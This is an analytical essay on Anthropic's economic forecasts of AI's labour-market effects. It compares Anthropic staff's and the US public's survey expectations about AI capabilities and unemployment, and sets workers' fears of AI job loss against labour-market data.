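Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that published the paper. Anthropic (2026) argues that research on AI's effects needs close contact with the most advanced systems, and its economic model does use information that outsiders lack. The starting figure for how much work AI touches and the evidence on automation both come from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In those records, people hand over the whole task in about half of conversations on the Claude website and about three-quarters of uses through the interface for software developers.

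These records describe Claude's customers. In *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, Albergotti (2025) calls Anthropic's models a favourite of software developers, and programmers may delegate more than accountants or teachers. Korinek and colleagues say their measure of exposure stands in for AI use in general, and that its concentration in knowledge work matches other researchers' surveys. The automation shares have less outside support.

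Albergotti also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of using safety and regulation to gain power and increase its valuation. Anthropic could benefit from forecasts that make AI look powerful and from forecasts that make its harms look manageable, and the explorer contains some of each. At least one choice went against the company's interest in making its product look powerful. The economists started their scenarios from gains of 35% to 57%, based mainly on field trials and studies of leading firms, even though conversations with Claude had suggested that AI makes tasks about five times as fast.

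Moll suggests, without assuming dishonesty, that people inside the AI industry extrapolate from their own work to the whole economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to Anthropic's staff in *The AI expectations gap* and found that they expect much faster progress than the public does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, according to *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax. The extreme scenario's 11.9% falls in that range, while the public's answers imply 4.6%. The company's economists do not estimate the probability of the scenario closest to his warning, which shows some independence but leaves readers without the judgement they would most like from people with inside information.

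Outsiders can check much of the work. The paper lists all 44 equations the model solves for each month, every parameter's value and the code for every survey answer, so an economist who distrusts Anthropic could rebuild the explorer and add falling demand or a government that responds. A review by people Anthropic chose can't replace that kind of test, and Anthropic says it did not ask its reviewers to endorse its conclusions.

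## Expectations about work: AI company staff, the public and the labour data

Anthropic's economists asked the company's own staff most of the survey questions they asked the public. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher and colleagues, compares the answers of 1,334 employees with those of the 10,980 US adults whose views the economic explorer displays. Both groups answered in August 2026. Other researchers have asked workers how likely they are to lose their jobs to AI within two years, an expectation that can be checked against labour statistics fairly soon.

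### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

The staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do, at least on the harder tasks. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report, gives the example of running and publishing a scientific study. Their answers diverge from 2027 onwards.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
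|---|---|---|
| AI can already run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027 | 58% | 22% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (workers) |
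| AI already cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% (people who use AI at work) |

For each task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of AI company staff.

The public could answer "not sure" on their questionnaire, while the staff could only skip a question, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. Between 12% and 21% of the public were unsure, depending on the question, and the economists left them out of the percentages. Including them would have lowered the public's 39% for a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%, so the true gap is probably a little wider than the published one.

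The percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. In *AI #191*, Zvi argues that far more than 58% of the staff should have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. Zvi considers the discovery clearly more likely than not, though not certain. If everyone at the company thought it 70% likely, all of them should have said yes. Only 58% did, so a large minority of the staff thought it probably wouldn't happen by then.

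### Abilities and effects

People can disagree about AI's economic impact because they expect it to have different abilities, or because they expect the same abilities to have different effects. Sacher and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes by asking the explorer's five questions, which cover AI's abilities separately from how people will use it and how quickly displaced workers will find new jobs. They also asked people what share of their own work they expected AI to do and what they expected to happen to unemployment.

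IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, says that most Anthropic staff expected US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected it to be about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% when they answered. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength.

An invented example shows why the similarity matters. Suppose that in both groups, each extra ten points a person answers for their own work goes with one extra point of expected unemployment. Someone who answers 75% will then expect 4.7 points more unemployment than someone who answers 28%, whoever employs them. The staff would be more pessimistic about jobs only because they expect AI to do more. If the groups had different ideas about how the labour market works, a member of staff and a member of the public who both answered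 50% would expect different unemployment rates. According to Park, Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups do not seem to have different theories of the labour market, but have had different experiences of what AI can do.

The economists also ran each person's answers through the model behind the explorer. The median result for 2030 was GDP growth of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, which is faster than in the model's own extreme scenario. The model uses the same equations for everyone, so the difference can come only from their answers.

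Working out which answer contributes most to the gap is harder because the model multiplies the answers. Suppose the public expects people to do 30% of work with AI and to be 40% more productive at it, an overall gain of 12%, while the staff expect 50% and 120%, a gain of 60%. Switching the public to the staff's productivity figure first adds 24 points, and then switching the share of work adds another 24. In the opposite order, the share adds 8 points and productivity adds 40. Averaging the two orders attributes 32 of the 48 points to productivity and 16 to the share of work. With the survey's real answers, beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

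The largest part of the difference in implied growth comes from the question about time savings. That question is about today's AI, although the model applies the answers to 2030. The two groups therefore differ in what they report about AI now as well as in what they expect, and the staff's 17.1% depends less on bold predictions than it seems to.

The staff may well be describing their own work accurately, but their reports are a poor guide to everyone else's. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly and a third saved at least an hour a week with it. Only 9% saved eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Anthropic's employees probably resemble that 9%. The growth figure implied by their answers is for an economy in which nearly all knowledge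 workers do too.

### How far the inference holds

The similar link to unemployment is some evidence that the two groups reason alike, but it could also arise because some people give high numbers to every question about AI and others give low ones. This habit would link any two answers in both groups, even if nobody had a theory about jobs. Sacher and colleagues could test for it by telling a random half of each group to assume that AI will do 30% of office work by 2030, telling the other half to assume 75%, and then asking about unemployment. If staff and public still answered alike, the case for a shared theory would be much stronger.

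The share of their own work that people expect AI to take on also depends on their occupation. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected the smallest share, according to IT之家. An electrician who answers 10% may still expect AI to put many programmers out of work. Such answers should weaken the link among the public, whose jobs vary far more than those at one company, so the close match between the two links is slightly surprising.

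*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over 7,300 US adults surveyed in October expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. AI company staff also expect fast growth and high unemployment. The two groups differ more about the size of the change than about its direction.

#### One company's staff

Technical jobs and regular use of AI explain only part of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports that Americans who work in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and that those of them who used AI regularly expected 40%. The 40% figure is 12 points above that of the average US worker but 35 points below that of Anthropic's staff.

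The remaining 35 points could have several causes. The staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. People who doubted that AI would change much also presumably applied less often to work at an AI company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who co-wrote the study, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its employees' experience could be an early sign of everyone else's. If he is right, Americans who use AI at work should report in early 2028 roughly the time savings that the staff reported in August 2026. If the gap instead comes from who chooses to join an AI company, the public's answers should rise much more slowly.

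The staff also have a financial interest in AI's success. They answered about three months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many of them presumably own some. Their prediction of over 12% unemployment does not necessarily go against that interest, because the company's value may depend on AI replacing workers. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* notes that Anthropic's filing for the share sale implied a market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. A forecast that AI will do most of their work is therefore good news for shareholders, even if it is bad news for employees elsewhere.

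Employees had little to gain from exaggerating in an internal poll, so dishonesty seems unlikely. Their financial stake more plausibly affects which evidence they find convincing. Polling former employees who have sold their shares and paying current ones for accurate short-term forecasts would both help check for such a bias.

Anthropic itself complicates the link between automation and unemployment. According to NDTV, 95% of its staff expected headcount to grow within a year. Yet the median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. A company can automate and hire at the same time if demand for its product grows fast enough, but few other companies are growing as fast as Anthropic. Even at Anthropic, the share of junior people among new technical staff has fallen sharply.

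#### Answers from one month

When Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, the median respondent's answers implied growth of 5.6%, close to August's 5.4%. This suggests that the public's figure is not just a result of chance in one sample. The staff were surveyed only once, between August 9 and 12, so we don't know whether their opinion is steady. It may not be, since people who watch AI progress daily have more news to react to. The earliest check on their views comes at the end of 2027, when it should be clear whether AI has made a discovery of the kind that 58% of them expected.

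### Fear of job loss and measured job loss

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, compares what workers fear with what has happened to jobs. The researchers surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, asking them how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years.

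The average answer was 20%. People who used AI at work averaged 25%, and people who didn't averaged 18%. Only one of the survey's six waves, in March 2026, put the question to all workers. The first wave did not include it, and the waves in between asked only AI users. The survey therefore cannot show whether fear among workers in general has risen or fallen.

Answers also vary widely around the average. Among non-users who had heard of generative AI, 53% put the chance below 5%, but a minority gave estimates high enough to raise the average to 18%. Among users, 40% put the chance below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

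A 20% chance of losing a job to AI within two years is high compared with ordinary job loss. In a 2024 survey by the New York Federal Reserve, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average. The measured rate was 16%, so they were only slightly optimistic. At that rate, about 29% of workers would lose a job within two years if each year's risk were independent, and the 20% chance of losing one to AI would be about two-thirds of that. Hartley and colleagues say it slightly exceeds the normal two-year rate from all causes, which could be true only if the same people tend to lose jobs year after year.

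To measure AI's actual effect on jobs, the researchers compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They predicted how much workers in each occupation would use AI from how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. If AI were eliminating jobs, employment in occupations with high predicted use should have fallen relative to the others after 2022.

| For every 10 points more predicted AI use | Estimate | Largest effect the data allow |
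|---|---|---|
| Change in job postings | −2.7% | About −8% |
| Change in the share of workers who become unemployed each month (normally about 1.1%) | +0.14 points | About +0.37 points |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and Hartley and colleagues say their results rule out anything close to the displacement that people fear. That claim seems a little strong, because an extra 0.37 points a month would add up to nearly nine moves into unemployment per hundred workers over two years, almost half of what the average worker fears. The data are most consistent with no effect, but they don't rule out a noticeable one.

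When Hartley and colleagues scored occupations with a measure from Anthropic, based largely on how people actually use its AI, they did find a drop in job postings, of 11% for every ten points of predicted use. They give this result little weight, since firms that already need to cut costs may be the quickest to adopt AI, in which case the cuts would explain the AI use and not the reverse. Layoffs did not rise significantly on this measure either.

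McCrory reached a similar conclusion with newer data. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 McCrory found unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Most of McCrory's colleagues at Anthropic expect a rate above 12% by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if most of the rise comes after July 2027.

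### Why a fear can run ahead of the data

Hartley and colleagues write that the fears "are not borne out", but their labour data barely overlap with the period those fears concern. Their job-postings data end in February 2025, before they had asked anyone about losing a job to AI, and their unemployment data end in late 2025. Workers surveyed in March 2026 gave their expectations for the period up to March 2028, so the paper's labour data cannot prove them wrong.

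Later figures allow a limited test of these expectations. If AI took the jobs of 20% of workers at an even pace over two years, about 0.8% would lose their jobs each month. That would raise the monthly flow into unemployment from the normal 1.1% to about 1.9%, and the unemployment rate would climb within a few months. But the rate was only 4.2% in June 2026. So losses on that scale are possible only if they come late in the two years, or if most displaced workers find another job almost at once.

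Later job losses are quite possible. Firms need time to reorganise around a new technology, and Anthropic suggests in its labour market research that AI's effects may look more like those of the internet or of trade with China than those of the pandemic, which pushed unemployment up within weeks. Gradual effects are hard to see in national figures because trade policy and the business cycle also affect them. Some of the losses may also fall on people who have not yet been hired. Hartley and colleagues note that other studies have found losses among young and entry-level workers, and layoff figures and surveys of workers' fears don't include people who never get a first job.

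Estimates of job loss are also harder to check if AI could threaten everyone's job at the same time. If a million people each face a separate 20% risk of losing their job, about 200,000 will lose it, so a much lower count would show that a 20% estimate was too pessimistic. Suppose instead that each worker thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a wave of automation that removes 80% of jobs. Each should still answer 20%, but if they are right, there is a three-in-four chance that the wave never comes and none of them loses a job to it. Few job losses from AI in 2028 would make their belief look less likely without refuting it.

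None of this shows that the fear is correct. The survey's wording may have raised the answers, since people often give too much weight to a cause that is named. Hartley and colleagues could test this by asking a random half of respondents first about the risk of job loss from any cause, and then how much of that risk comes from AI.

Hartley and colleagues' best evidence that workers' fears are informed is that people who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours of AI use a week goes with a 3.2-point higher fear of job loss. The more fearful users are more likely to use AI for programming or designing technology, while the less fearful are more likely to use it for writing (49% against 34%). Hartley and colleagues think that people who watch AI do the central part of their job conclude that it could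 replace them, while people who use it for drafting see it as an assistant. Another possibility is that employers who plan job cuts push their staff to use AI, so the same people use it heavily and are at risk of losing their jobs.

Anthropic's Public Record poll seems to conflict with this, since daily users of AI at work were less worried about job loss than people who never used it. But the poll measured worry, and a programmer who could easily find another job may think redundancy fairly likely without worrying about it.

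### What people do about their expectations

A stated expectation carries more weight if people act on it. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier studies in which workers at higher risk of layoff changed their spending before any job loss, and another that links beliefs about layoffs to searching for work. These studies concern layoffs in general. The paper does not report whether the workers who feared AI most had saved more, retrained or looked for a different occupation, so applying the earlier findings to AI is an assumption. That assumption is reasonable for people who put the chance above 50%, but much less so for those who had never thought about it before being asked.

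Records of AI use link beliefs to behaviour more directly, though they cover only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic (2026) connected survey answers from Claude users to their usage data. Those who handed over the most work expected AI to take on more of their tasks, and they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. According to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*, about 9,700 people took part, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within twelve months. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, and respondents worried more about junior colleagues.

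In an earlier Anthropic survey, by contrast, the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about displacement. The two findings may be about different people. Someone who chooses to delegate work may feel in control of the tool, while someone whose tasks have suddenly become quick may wonder what their employer will do with the spare hours. Both surveys cover only Claude users, and neither shows whether beliefs lead to use or result from it.

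A better study would ask the same workers every few months for their probability of losing their job to AI, and record their savings, training, job applications and any layoffs. It could also give a random half of them accurate figures on layoffs in their occupation. If those workers lowered their estimates and then saved less or dropped a course, it would show that the stated probabilities had been guiding their decisions.
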